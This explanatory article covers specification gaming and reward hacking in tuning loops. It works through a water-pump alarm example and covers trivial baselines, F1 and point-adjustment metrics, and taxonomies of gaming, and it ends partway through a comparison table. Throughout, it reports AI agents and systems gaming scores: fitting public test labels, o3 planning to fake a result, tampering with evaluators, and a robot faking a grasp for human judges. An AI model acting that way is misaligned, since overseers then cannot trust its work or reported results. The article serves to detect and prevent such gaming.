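# Specification gaming and reward hacking in threshold-tuning loops: why passing a benchmark is not enough

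## What a tuning loop is and what its score leaves out

A tuning loop repeatedly changes a system's parameters, scores the result on a fixed set of test cases and keeps whatever scores best. Engineers use such loops to choose the cut-off for a smoke detector, a spam filter or a medical alert, and increasingly to rewrite the instructions and code of AI systems. The procedure takes few resources and is easy to automate, but it raises the score whether or not the system gets better at its job. Researchers use the terms *specification gaming* and *reward hacking* for cases where the score rises in a way that doesn't help the people who chose it. One of the simplest cases is an alarm that never misses a fault because it always sounds.

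Take an invented alarm on a water pump. Every hour a program turns the pump's vibration into a reading between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds if the reading is above a *threshold*, a cut-off that turns a numerical output into a decision. The engineers have recordings of 1,000 hours, and a maintenance crew has marked the 50 hours that contained a fault. To set the threshold, the engineers run this loop:

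1. Choose a value for the parameter, here the threshold. Say 0.70.
2. Replay the *suite*, the fixed set of test cases, which here means all 1,000 hours.
3. Compare the alarm's behaviour with the crew's marks and compute the *score*, the number the loop is there to raise.
4. Apply the selection rule: if the score beats the best so far, keep the new value, and otherwise drop it.
5. Return to step 1 with another value, until the values or the time run out.

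Tuning loops choose the next value in different ways. A grid search tries every value at a fixed spacing, an evolutionary search mutates the better ones, and an AI agent reads the earlier results and proposes a value. None of these methods requires any understanding of pumps or of the flaws in the *evaluator*, which is the code, labels and judges that turn a system's output into a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that merely retaining high-scoring outputs, as step 4 does, can concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes.

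### The numbers behind the alarm

Suppose that at a threshold of 0.70 the 1,000 hours fall out like this:

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 40 | 30 |
| Alarm stays silent | 10 | 920 |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix, and the usual scores come from its four counts. The *base rate* is the share of hours with a fault, 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that signalled a real fault, 40 out of 70, or 57%. *Recall* is the share of faults that set off the alarm, 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Accuracy* is the share of all hours in which the alarm was correct, 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67. The 920 hours with no fault and no alarm count towards accuracy but not F1.

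Four thresholds, with invented counts for the two in the middle, give these results:

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always sounds) | 50 | 950 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 110 | 30% | 96% | 88.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 30 | 57% | 80% | 96% | 0.67 |
| 1 (never sounds) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 95% | 0 |

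A loop that maximises recall will settle on an alarm that always sounds, because that alarm's recall is 100%. An alarm that never sounds is right in all 950 fault-free hours, so its accuracy is 95%, one point below the best working setting in the table. Compared with that silent alarm, a working one gets one more hour right for each fault it catches and one more wrong for each false alarm, so its accuracy is higher only if its precision is above 50%. With a somewhat worse sensor, no threshold would reach that precision except by hardly ever sounding, and a loop tuned for accuracy could end up switching the alarm off. F1 is low at both extremes in this example, but among alarms that ignore their sensor, the one that always sounds still has the highest F1.

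### Score and goal

The *goal* is what the people running the loop want, and the score stands in for it. For the pump, the goal is roughly to have few wrecked pumps and little wasted work, and no column of the table measures that. Suppose a missed fault costs $5,000 in repairs and a false alarm costs $100 of the crew's time. The 0.70 setting, which has the best accuracy and F1, then costs $53,000 over the 1,000 hours, while the 0.50 setting costs $21,000. Even the dollar figure leaves out a good deal, including whether the alarm sounds early enough for anyone to act, whether the crew still responds to the hundredth false alarm, and whether the crew marked the right hours as faults.

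In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a stand-in measure as "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true measure. Accuracy fails this test in the pump example, because moving from a threshold of 0.50 to an alarm that never sounds raises accuracy from 88.8% to 95% but also raises the bill from $21,000 to $250,000. Wahi notes that an exploit can also raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

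A *degenerate value* is a parameter setting that scores well while the system no longer does its job. If the score is recall, a threshold at which the alarm always sounds is degenerate. The same problem occurs in much more complicated systems. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, instead of stacking it. The designers had not specified that the red block should be upright or that it should sit over the blue one, and Krakovna and colleagues remark that such omissions are easy to make.

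### Two failures with different remedies

A disappointing result from a tuning loop can come from either of two faults, and it matters a great deal which.

*Overfitting* means fitting chance features of the suite's cases, so that the gain disappears on new ones. Suppose the engineers refine their search to steps of 0.0001 and the loop settles on 0.7132. By chance, three of the 30 false alarms had readings between 0.70 and 0.7132 and none of the faults did, so F1 rises from 0.667 to 0.684. That gain will probably disappear on the next 1,000 hours.

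A *misspecified score* rewards the wrong behaviour on new cases as well as old ones. For example, an alarm that always sounds will have 100% recall however many new hours of data it is tested on.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) similarly distinguishes a wrong objective, which leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from a correct objective that a system fails to meet because it has too little data or poorly chosen data.

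Overfitting and a misspecified score need different remedies. To guard against overfitting, the people running the loop can collect more cases, try fewer settings, or keep back a *held-out set* of cases used only to check the loop's result. None of these measures corrects a misspecified score. A held-out set will confirm the 100% recall, and someone who takes this as independent evidence that the threshold is good will be more misled than before. The only remedy is to change what the score rewards, for instance by adding a *gate*, a minimum or maximum that a result has to meet, such as a precision of at least 30%. But a better score does not prevent overfitting. An engineer who fixes the score by replacing recall with F1, then tries 10,000 thresholds on the same 50 faults, still has an overfitting problem.

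Two cases from 2026 show the failures nearly in isolation. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task the input data were random noise and every label was a coin flip, so no honest method could do better than 50% in the long run. An agent could still raise its public score by fitting the particular labels in the public test set, but testing on more data would have exposed any such gain. In the runs on this task that the judges classed as reward hacking, accuracy was typically 25 percentage points lower on a hidden set than on the public one, compared with half a point lower in the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the size of the gap is partly a result of how they classified the runs.

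Wahi describes the other case, a production system in which an AI judge checked the reasons another model gave for its findings. A change to the model's prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained vocabulary that the judge rated highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed. A fresh batch of cases would very likely have shown the same jump, because the judge would have rated the same words highly there too.

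Definitions in the literature do not always distinguish the two. Prasad and colleagues describe reward hacking as cheating to inflate a score "in a way that does not generalize". This fits their tasks, where the shortcuts stop working on the hidden data. In the pump example, though, their definition would not count an alarm that always sounds as reward hacking, because its perfect recall generalizes to all future recordings.

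### Where the names come from

The oldest of the names is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Amodei and colleagues listed the law as one of several sources of "reward hacking", a term their paper made standard in AI safety. In their example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses normally tracks how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. "Specification gaming" spread through a list of examples that Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, began publishing in 2018. Krakovna and colleagues later defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal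 specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many writers now use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does too, and it also separates flaws in the reward from loopholes in the environment.

Sources differ on whether reward hacking requires training. In the narrow sense, it happens during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term for any cheating on a task, but notes that METR's own tests give the model no reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note both usages and call what models do after training "specification gaming". A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues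 for naming the two phenomena separately because they can occur independently and need different fixes. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, uses a broad definition that requires only that one measure stand in for another.

Usage also differs on intent. The formal definitions fairly uniformly leave it out. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require only that an action score highly and that the developers or users did not intend it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) attributes reward hacking purely to structural incentives and contrasts it with sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. In everyday use, "cheating" suggests that the cheater knows the action is wrong, and recent models sometimes appear to know this. After OpenAI's o3 planned to fake a result, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. A grid search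 over thresholds has no reward and no intentions, so only the broad sense of the term covers it, which makes that sense the useful one here.

### Who runs such loops in 2026

Engineers setting cut-offs are the traditional users of tuning loops. They typically search over one or a few numbers and can inspect a plot of every setting.

Prompt optimisers run the same loop, with the instruction given to a language model as the parameter. The program rewrites the instruction, scores the model's answers and keeps the better version. GEPA, an optimiser from 2025, achieved strong results with comparatively few trial runs, although Wahi cites other studies in which simpler search or retraining did better on some tasks. One advantage of a prompt is that a person can read it before accepting it. Its effects are harder to foresee, because one added line can change a model's behaviour considerably, and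 a bad line affects every later input.

AI agents also improve code against a metric, often with nobody watching. One example is autoresearch, an open-source project by the software developer Andrej Karpathy. In a typical loop, used in an experiment by Prasad and colleagues, the agent edits a file of code, runs a read-only evaluator on a public test set, logs the attempt, and repeats until its time is up. Across seven agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

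Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, and an agent that can edit code has more ways to go wrong than a search over a single number. But Wahi shows that a loop's exposure also depends on how close the exploit lies to the starting point, because a small change is enough to reach a nearby one. On the pump, the exploit lies within the range of the search. A grid search from 0 to 1 starts with an alarm that always sounds and ends with one that never sounds, and it will keep either one if that setting scores best.

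## What a useless system would score

Before starting a search, it makes sense to work out what an alarm that ignores its sensor would score. This is the *trivial baseline*, the score of a system that ignores its input, such as one that gives a constant or random answer. If the trivial baseline already passes the gate, or comes close to the result the engineers hope for, they should change the score before tuning anything. The check usually takes minutes and finds misspecified scores that a held-out set would not reveal.

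### Five things to feed the evaluator

Before the first round of tuning, the engineers run the evaluator on outputs that can't reflect any skill:

1. A constant answer. The pump alarm sounds every hour, then never. A chatbot gives the same sentence in reply to every question.
2. Each threshold at its extremes. In a system with several thresholds, the engineers move each one to its lowest and highest value while leaving the others alone, since one extreme value can be enough to disable the system.
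3. Random outputs. They replace the pump's readings with random numbers and let the loop pick the best threshold, as it would for real readings.
4. An untrained model. They score the model with its random starting weights, or skip the model and use the raw input as its output.
5. Broken or missing output. They submit empty files, missing values, text in the wrong format and runs that timed out.

All five are worth trying, because a score can be low for one and high for another. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested twelve scores for anomaly detectors, programs that look for unusual stretches in a stream of measurements, on 250 recordings. On one score, a variant of the area under the precision-recall curve, random noise had a median of 0.01. An engineer who tried only noise would have thought the score was safe. But the best useless output, typically a constant, had a median of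 0.51, the same as the best of six real detectors. On several other scores, the type of noise also mattered, and a slowly drifting random series did better than independent random numbers because it resembles the smooth output of a real detector.

Broken output needs a separate test because its score often depends on how the evaluator is written. An alarm that never sounds has a precision of 0 divided by 0, and if the code returns 1 in that case, the alarm gets perfect precision. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, any "greater than" comparison with a missing number is false, so a pump whose sensor has failed never sets off the alarm. For the same reason, if the loop's first score is missing, no later score can beat it. A default value for unreadable answers can also give a good score to a prompt that has stopped working.

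For AI agents, the simplest useless system is one that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Another 2% of the tasks only required certain text to appear in the reply, so an agent that printed the entire database would also pass those. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the AI judge accepted an empty reply where the correct answer was "N/A".

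Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the results of trivial agents, and some newer benchmarks do this. In *MultiVerse* (2026), an agent that gave one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools passed 0 of 397 tasks. That is a good sign, but it rules out only this one exploit. For example, a do-nothing agent wouldn't have revealed the trick of printing the database.

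### What a blind guess earns on common scores

For yes-or-no decisions, the expected scores of constant and random answers can be calculated without running them. In *The Dutch Draw*, van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) derive formulas for the expected score of a system that picks a fixed share of the cases at random and calls those positive. They then choose the share that gives the highest expected score. For most metrics, the best choice is to call everything positive or everything negative. A follow-up, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), proves that no other system that ignores its input has a higher expected score, as long as the score doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

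The table gives these baselines first for any base rate b, then for the pump, where b is 5%. The last column shows the working alarm's scores at a threshold of 0.70. Specificity is the share of fault-free hours in which the alarm stays silent, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The Matthews coefficient measures the correlation between alarms and faults.

| Score | Best expected value for a blind system | On the pump | Working alarm |
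|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Precision | b | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | the larger of b and 1 − b | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 2b/(1 + b) | 0.095 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

A system that always raises the alarm beats the working alarm on recall, and one that never does beats it on specificity, so neither measure is enough on its own. To make the other scores comparable, engineers can rescale each one so that the trivial baseline is 0 and a perfect result is 1. The working alarm's accuracy then drops from 0.96 to 0.20, while its F1 becomes 0.63.

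Real models sometimes score below the baseline. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard models, with default settings, to predict heart disease in a dataset where 139 of 303 patients had it. Calling every patient ill gives an F1 of 0.629, and two of the five models, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, scored lower. Their test set had only about 30 patients, so the shortfall could be due to chance, but nobody should accept either model on that evidence.

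### Why F1 favours an alarm that always sounds

Engineers often choose F1 for rare events because, unlike accuracy, it gives no credit to a system that never flags a case. But *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that an uninformative classifier gets its highest expected F1 by calling every case positive, whatever the base rate.

The proof is short. Suppose that a of the n cases are truly positive, so that b = a/n, and that the classifier calls c cases positive. It knows nothing, so each of those c cases is truly positive with probability b, and the expected number of true positives is cb. In terms of counts, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The denominator equals a + c, since a = TP + FN and c = TP + FP. Therefore:

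expected F1 = 2cb/(a + c)

The fraction c/(a + c) increases with c, so the best choice of c is its maximum, n. Substituting c = n and a = bn gives 2b/(1 + b).

A system that labels every case positive has an F1 of about 0.10 at the pump's base rate of 5%, 0.67 at a base rate of 50%, and 0.95 at 90%. An F1 of 0.9 can therefore be excellent at a base rate of 5%, but at 90% it is lower than the score from labeling every case positive.

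The same paper shows that the best threshold for an informative classifier is half the best F1 it can achieve, provided that its outputs are *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that, for example, 30% of the cases it rates at 0.3 are positive. Calling one more case positive, with probability s, adds 2s to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1, or equivalently if s is greater than half of it.

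The threshold that maximizes F1 can never be above 0.5, and it drops as the classifier gets worse, so a poor classifier calls cases positive more readily than a good one. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.9 should call a case positive from a probability of 0.45, but one whose best F1 is 0.2 should do so from 0.10. Whether a given case counts as positive also depends on the other cases in the batch, because they affect the best achievable F1.

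A threshold based on costs doesn't move like this. A missed fault on the pump costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, so the alarm should sound whenever the probability of a fault is above about 2%, however good the sensor is. A score in dollars still has a trivial baseline, though. If the sensor fails and every hour looks the same, the probability of a fault is 5% each hour, so the cheapest policy is to sound the alarm all the time. That costs $95,000, compared with $250,000 for an alarm that never sounds. The working alarm costs $53,000, which the engineers should compare with the $95,000 because it is the lower of the two baselines.

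### "Platypus" on a third of the documents

A single alarm that always sounds has a low F1 when faults are rare, so somebody would probably notice. The problem is harder to see when the score is an average over many thresholds. Lipton and colleagues encountered this problem while building a system to tag biomedical articles with index terms from a list of 26,853. Their model estimated each term's probability from the words in an article's title and abstract. To save time, they compressed the word data, which can erase the signal from very rare words. This left the model with almost no information for predicting some rare terms.

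The thresholds were set to maximise *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each term. The best F1 was 0.916 for "Humans", with a threshold of 0.458, and 0.00047 for "Platypus", with a threshold of 0.00023. Both thresholds are half the best F1, as the theorem predicts. Because the threshold for "Platypus" was so low, the system assigned the term to 980 documents, more than a third of the test set and nearly as many as the 1,028 it tagged "Middle Aged". It assigned "Phosphinic Acids" almost as often as "Female".

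Macro F1 hid all this because each term contributes only 1/26,853 of the average. The nonsensical "Platypus" tags even raised it slightly. If the system had never used the tag, the term's F1 would have been 0 instead of 0.00047, and macro F1 would have been lower by less than 0.00000002, but a tuning loop will accept even a gain that small.

Another way to combine the terms is *micro F1*, which adds up the true and false positives of all the terms before computing a single F1. The 980 tags would count as a large number of errors, and the best policy for a rare term the model knows nothing about is never to use it. The authors saw no irregularities in the predictions they tuned for micro F1. But rare terms hardly affect micro F1, so a system could ignore them all and lose little of its score. A simple check for either average is to compare how often the system assigns each label with how often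 the label is correct, which would reveal a threshold that puts "Platypus" on a third of medical articles.

### One alarm for a whole anomaly

Some scoring rules raise the trivial baseline's score from nearly zero to nearly perfect. The best-documented example comes from anomaly detection. An anomaly in a factory or a water system can last for thousands of time steps, but a single alert during that time may be good enough, since it will bring an engineer. Xu and colleagues therefore introduced a rule called *point adjustment* in 2018. If a detector sounds at least once during an anomaly, the rule gives it credit for every step of that anomaly. The evaluator then computes F1 as usual.

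Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that random numbers score extremely well under this rule. Suppose a "detector" produces a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and raises an alarm when the number is above a threshold δ. The data contain one anomalous stretch, which is L steps long and makes up a share b of the total.

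The chance that the detector stays silent at any one step is δ. The chance that it stays silent throughout the stretch is δ^L, that is, δ multiplied by itself L times. If it sounds even once, it gets credit for the whole stretch, so its expected recall is:

R = 1 − δ^L

Outside the stretch it gives a false alarm with probability 1 − δ at each step. Its precision is the credited share of the data divided by everything it marks as anomalous:

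P = bR/(bR + (1 − b)(1 − δ))

(The formula for recall in the main text of the paper contains a stray factor of 1/b. The appendix has the correct version.)

Because L is an exponent, a detector can sound very rarely and still be almost certain to hit a long stretch. With L = 1,000, b = 5% and δ = 0.996, recall is 98%, precision is 93% and F1 is about 0.95.

The recording has 20,000 steps, and the detector raises an alarm at about 80 of them. Around four of those alarms fall inside the anomaly by chance, and the other 76 are false. Point adjustment turns the four hits into 1,000 true positives but leaves the 76 false alarms unchanged. Without the adjustment, the same 80 alarms would have an F1 of less than 0.01.

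An alarm that sounds at every step would get only 0.095, because the adjustment doesn't raise its score. Here a random output scores ten times as high as the best constant output, so an engineer who tested only constant outputs would have missed the problem. The theorem about blind systems still holds, because it covers only scores that ignore the order of the cases.

Kim and colleagues compared a random score with seven published methods on five widely used datasets. SWaT and WADI come from water-system testbeds, SMD from server machines, and MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft. In every case they used the threshold that gave the best result.

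| Dataset | Anomalous share b | 2b/(1 + b) | Random, plain F1 | Random, adjusted F1 | Best published method, adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.33% | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| WADI | 5.77% | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.965 | 0.855 |
| SMD | 4.21% | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.944 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.942 |

With point adjustment, random numbers had a higher F1 than all seven methods on four of the five datasets. On WADI they scored 0.965, against 0.855 for the best method. Kim and colleagues attribute the exception, SMD, to its short anomalies (90 steps on average) and low anomaly rate. Without the adjustment, the F1 of random numbers is almost exactly 2b/(1 + b), where b is the fraction of steps that are anomalous. The theorem on F1 predicts this value, because the best threshold for random numbers flags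 practically every step.

This is a misspecified score, so a held-out set would be no protection.

### What an untrained model can do

Without the adjustment, random numbers are a very easy baseline to beat. Kim and colleagues also tried an untrained neural network. Many anomaly detectors learn to reproduce normal data and treat a large reproduction error as a sign of an anomaly. An untrained network outputs values near zero whatever it receives, so its error is about the size of the input. That error is a useful signal if anomalies tend to be spikes.

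On SWaT, the untrained network had a plain F1 of 0.789, compared with 0.216 for random numbers. The best of the seven trained methods, GDN, reached 0.81. On WADI, the untrained network scored 0.331, and six of the seven trained methods scored lower. The other, GDN, scored 0.57. Across the five datasets, GDN beat both the untrained network and the raw input on four.

An untrained model can still score points on easy test data, so its score shows how much of the trained model's score comes from the data being easy. The difference between the two scores is what training added, which on SWaT was about two points for the best method. For a tuning loop, the equivalent is to score the starting version of the system and a crude rule, such as "sound the alarm if the vibration is high", before crediting the loop with any improvement.

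### Repairs to point adjustment

Kim and colleagues hesitate to fix this by going back to plain F1 alone, because the labels are unreliable. People often mark a whole period as anomalous although the system behaved normally for parts of it, and plain F1 then penalises a detector for correctly raising no alarm during those parts. Their compromise, PA%K, gives credit for the whole period only if the detector flags more than K% of its steps. It is the same as point adjustment at K = 0 and plain F1 at K = 100. They suggest choosing a higher K if the labels are reliable. Alternatively, an evaluator can compute F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and report the area under the curve.

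It's easy to see why this hurts a random detector. To cover 20% of a long stretch by chance, it has to sound about 20% of the time everywhere, including during normal operation. With K written as a fraction, its best F1 on long stretches is then roughly:

2b/(2b + (1 − b)K)

With 5% anomalies, the formula gives 0.34 at K = 20% and 0.17 at K = 50%, compared with nearly 1 under point adjustment. On SWaT, Kim and colleagues measured an area under the curve of 0.41 for random scores, close to the 0.43 the formula predicts, and 0.88 for a trained network. PA%K therefore separates random scores from a trained network, but its trivial baseline is well above zero and rises with the anomaly rate.

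Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detector*, are unsure whether PA%K is much of an improvement. In their simulations with K = 20%, detectors that found less than a quarter of the anomalies could still score close to 0.8. Point adjustment inflates a hit to the length of the anomaly but counts a false alarm as a single step, so the researchers widen each false alarm to the length of an anomaly too. In the example above, the 76 false alarms would then cover nearly all of the normal data, and the F1 of random noise would drop to about 2b/(1 + b), the same as for plain F1.

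Later work is more favourable to PA%K. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, find that its coverage rule suppresses lucky hits, but that the metric is sensitive to K and to the length of the anomalies. It may undervalue an adequate detection of a short anomaly, and it can also be too lenient on one. If an anomaly lasts four steps, a single alarm covers 25% of it, so K = 20% is no stricter than point adjustment.

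*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that a score for anomaly detectors should have, such as rewarding fewer false alarms and earlier detection. It proves that none of 37 existing metrics has all nine. PA%K fully satisfies only two: it scores catching an anomaly above missing it, and its score doesn't change with where in a normal period the false alarms fall. Whether it satisfies two others depends on K. The test is strict, since a single counterexample counts as a failure. Plain F1, for example, fails the property of rewarding fewer false alarms because a detector that catches nothing scores 0 however many false alarms it raises.

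Wagner and colleagues then construct a metric, LARM, that has all nine properties but would be a poor choice for a tuning loop. Each false alarm subtracts at least two points, while all the correct detections together add less than one, so any detector with even one false alarm scores below a detector that never sounds. A loop tuned on LARM would switch the pump alarm off unless it found a threshold with no false alarms. Wagner and colleagues recognise that this strictness won't suit every application, and their second metric, ALARM, lets the user set how many false alarms one detection is worth, with a default of two.

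Lyu, who didn't propose any of the metrics involved, ran the most direct test of the repair. On the 250 recordings, a single random output reached 90% of the best real detector's score in 1% to 2% of cases under PA%K. Even the best of 41 useless outputs had a median score of 0.16 at K = 20% and 0.10 at K = 50%, while the best real detectors had 0.98 and 0.85. Under point adjustment, the useless outputs had 0.98 and the real detectors 1.00.

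These recordings are favourable to PA%K because anomalies typically make up only 0.34% of each. Anomalies typically make up 10% of recordings in another benchmark, NAB, and there the best of 41 useless outputs reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score in 25% to 29% of cases. The larger share of anomalies is probably part of the reason, since the formula gives a random detector 0.53 on NAB at K = 20%. Lyu did not test SWaT or WADI, the water datasets on which random numbers had scored so highly.

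Point adjustment is still used. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), which proposes a new detection method, reports the adjusted F1 alongside plain F1 and the area under the PA%K curve, and notes that the adjusted figure can be too high. Reporting all three is better than reporting the adjusted F1 alone, but each still needs to be compared with a trivial baseline on the same dataset. By the formula above, random numbers would have an area under the PA%K curve of about 0.27 on WADI and 0.44 on SMAP. A detector with an area of 0.40 would therefore be clearly better than chance on WADI and slightly worse on SMAP.

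## The kinds of gaming and the signs of each

Comparing a score with its trivial baseline catches systems that ignore their input, but not systems that use their input and still earn points in the wrong way, for example by repeating phrases that an AI judge scores highly. An engineer with a suspiciously good result also needs to know which part of the set-up to inspect. The score can diverge from the goal in five places: the formula of the score, the cases and their labels, the evaluator's code, the biases of a judge, and the system's access to the answers or the evaluator.

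### Five places to look

The formula is at fault if it rewards the wrong behaviour even when the labels are right and the code has no bugs. The standard examples are old, and many are on Krakovna's list. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the program scored 20% more than human players. An older example comes from GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving patches. Its testers gave it a broken sorting program and checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version passed by returning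 an empty list, which counts as sorted.

The sign of a bad scoring formula is a decline in something it leaves out, such as the number of races finished or how few alarms go off per week, while the score rises. Engineers will notice this only if they record such quantities alongside the score.

The labels may also be wrong. Suppose the maintenance crew opened the pump only when an older alarm had sounded. Any fault the older alarm missed would be recorded as a fault-free hour. If a new alarm caught those faults, they would be counted as false alarms, and the loop would tend to select a threshold that missed them too. To check for this, engineers can ask a specialist to judge a sample of the cases where the system and the label disagree, without saying which verdict came from the system. If the specialist often agrees with the system, the labels need correcting. Fresh recordings will reveal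 the problem only if someone labels them in a different way.

Even with correct labels, a loop can overfit the particular cases. The sign is a gain that comes from only a handful of them.

The evaluator's code has to handle errors, gaps and odd formats that the formula on paper doesn't mention. Suppose the loop also tunes a filter that discards noisy readings, and the evaluator skips any hour without a reading. The loop can then raise F1 by discarding the difficult hours. A filter that discards 900 of the 1,000 hours might leave an alarm that is perfect on the other 100 and useless the rest of the time. The counts would reveal this, so an evaluator should report how many cases it scored, how many it skipped and how many it gave a default value. A sudden run of identical scores is another warning sign.

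A judge, whether a person or an AI model, has preferences that good work usually satisfies but that bad work can satisfy too. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like the behaviour they wanted. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A second camera would have shown that it wasn't holding the object. One sign that a system is exploiting a judge's preferences is that the judge's ratings rise while a measure that doesn't depend on the judge stays flat. With text, another sign is that the same phrases recur in every answer.

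Finally, a system that can reach the answers or the evaluator may owe its score to that access. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that the real setting wouldn't offer. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures tampering with the evaluator as a separate problem in machine-learning tasks. A grid search over thresholds can do neither, but an agent that edits code often can. The usual sign is a result that is too good, such as a jump to 100% or a pass on a *canary case*, a test case that no system can pass legitimately. The score will also drop if the engineers run the same version without access to the answers or the evaluator.

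Agents can also show signs of gaming in the code they write and the files they change. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to game and compared three ways of detecting gaming: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an AI judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

### Other ways to divide the subject

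These five places tell an engineer where to look, but not why a score that used to be reliable has stopped being so. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant address that question in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which distinguishes four variants:

- *Regressional*: the score equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favours lucky errors. If true quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores d points above average is on average only d × Q/(Q + E) points better, where Q is the variance of true quality and E the variance of the error. When the variances are equal, half of any lead is luck.
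- *Extremal*: score and goal move together over the usual range but not at the extremes. Lowering the pump's threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 raises recall and cuts the bill, but lowering it further, to 0, raises both.
- *Causal*: the score goes with the goal without bringing it about. Low vibration readings go with healthy pumps, but padding the sensor with rubber lowers the readings without repairing anything.
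- *Adversarial*: someone with a different goal learns how the score works and exploits it. A supplier who is paid by the score might find out which recordings are in the suite and build an alarm for those.

The variants are most useful for predicting the effect of more searching. Regressional error makes progress look larger than it is, but if the error is equally large for every version, the highest-scoring one is still the best bet. Extremal failures are more dangerous because a longer or wider search can take the system past the point where performance on the goal starts to decline. In the causal case, more searching doesn't help if the loop can change only the measurement and not the thing it measures. In the adversarial case, an adversary may respond to each fix with a new exploit.

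*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models, takes a third approach. It starts from the observation that a score compresses many qualities into one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one with the right answer. The survey distinguishes four levels of exploitation. At the feature level, a model exaggerates surface traits that raters like, such as length or flattery. At the representation level, it takes a shortcut to the answer, such as a guess with invented reasoning. At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of a judge or checking program. At the environment level, it alters the tests, logs or tools that people use to supervise it.

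Applied to examples from the pump and from AI systems, the three classifications give roughly this:

| Example | Place | Goodhart variant | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm that always sounds, tuned for recall | Formula | Extremal | Representation |
| Threshold of 0.7132, fitted to three chance readings | Cases | Regressional | Representation |
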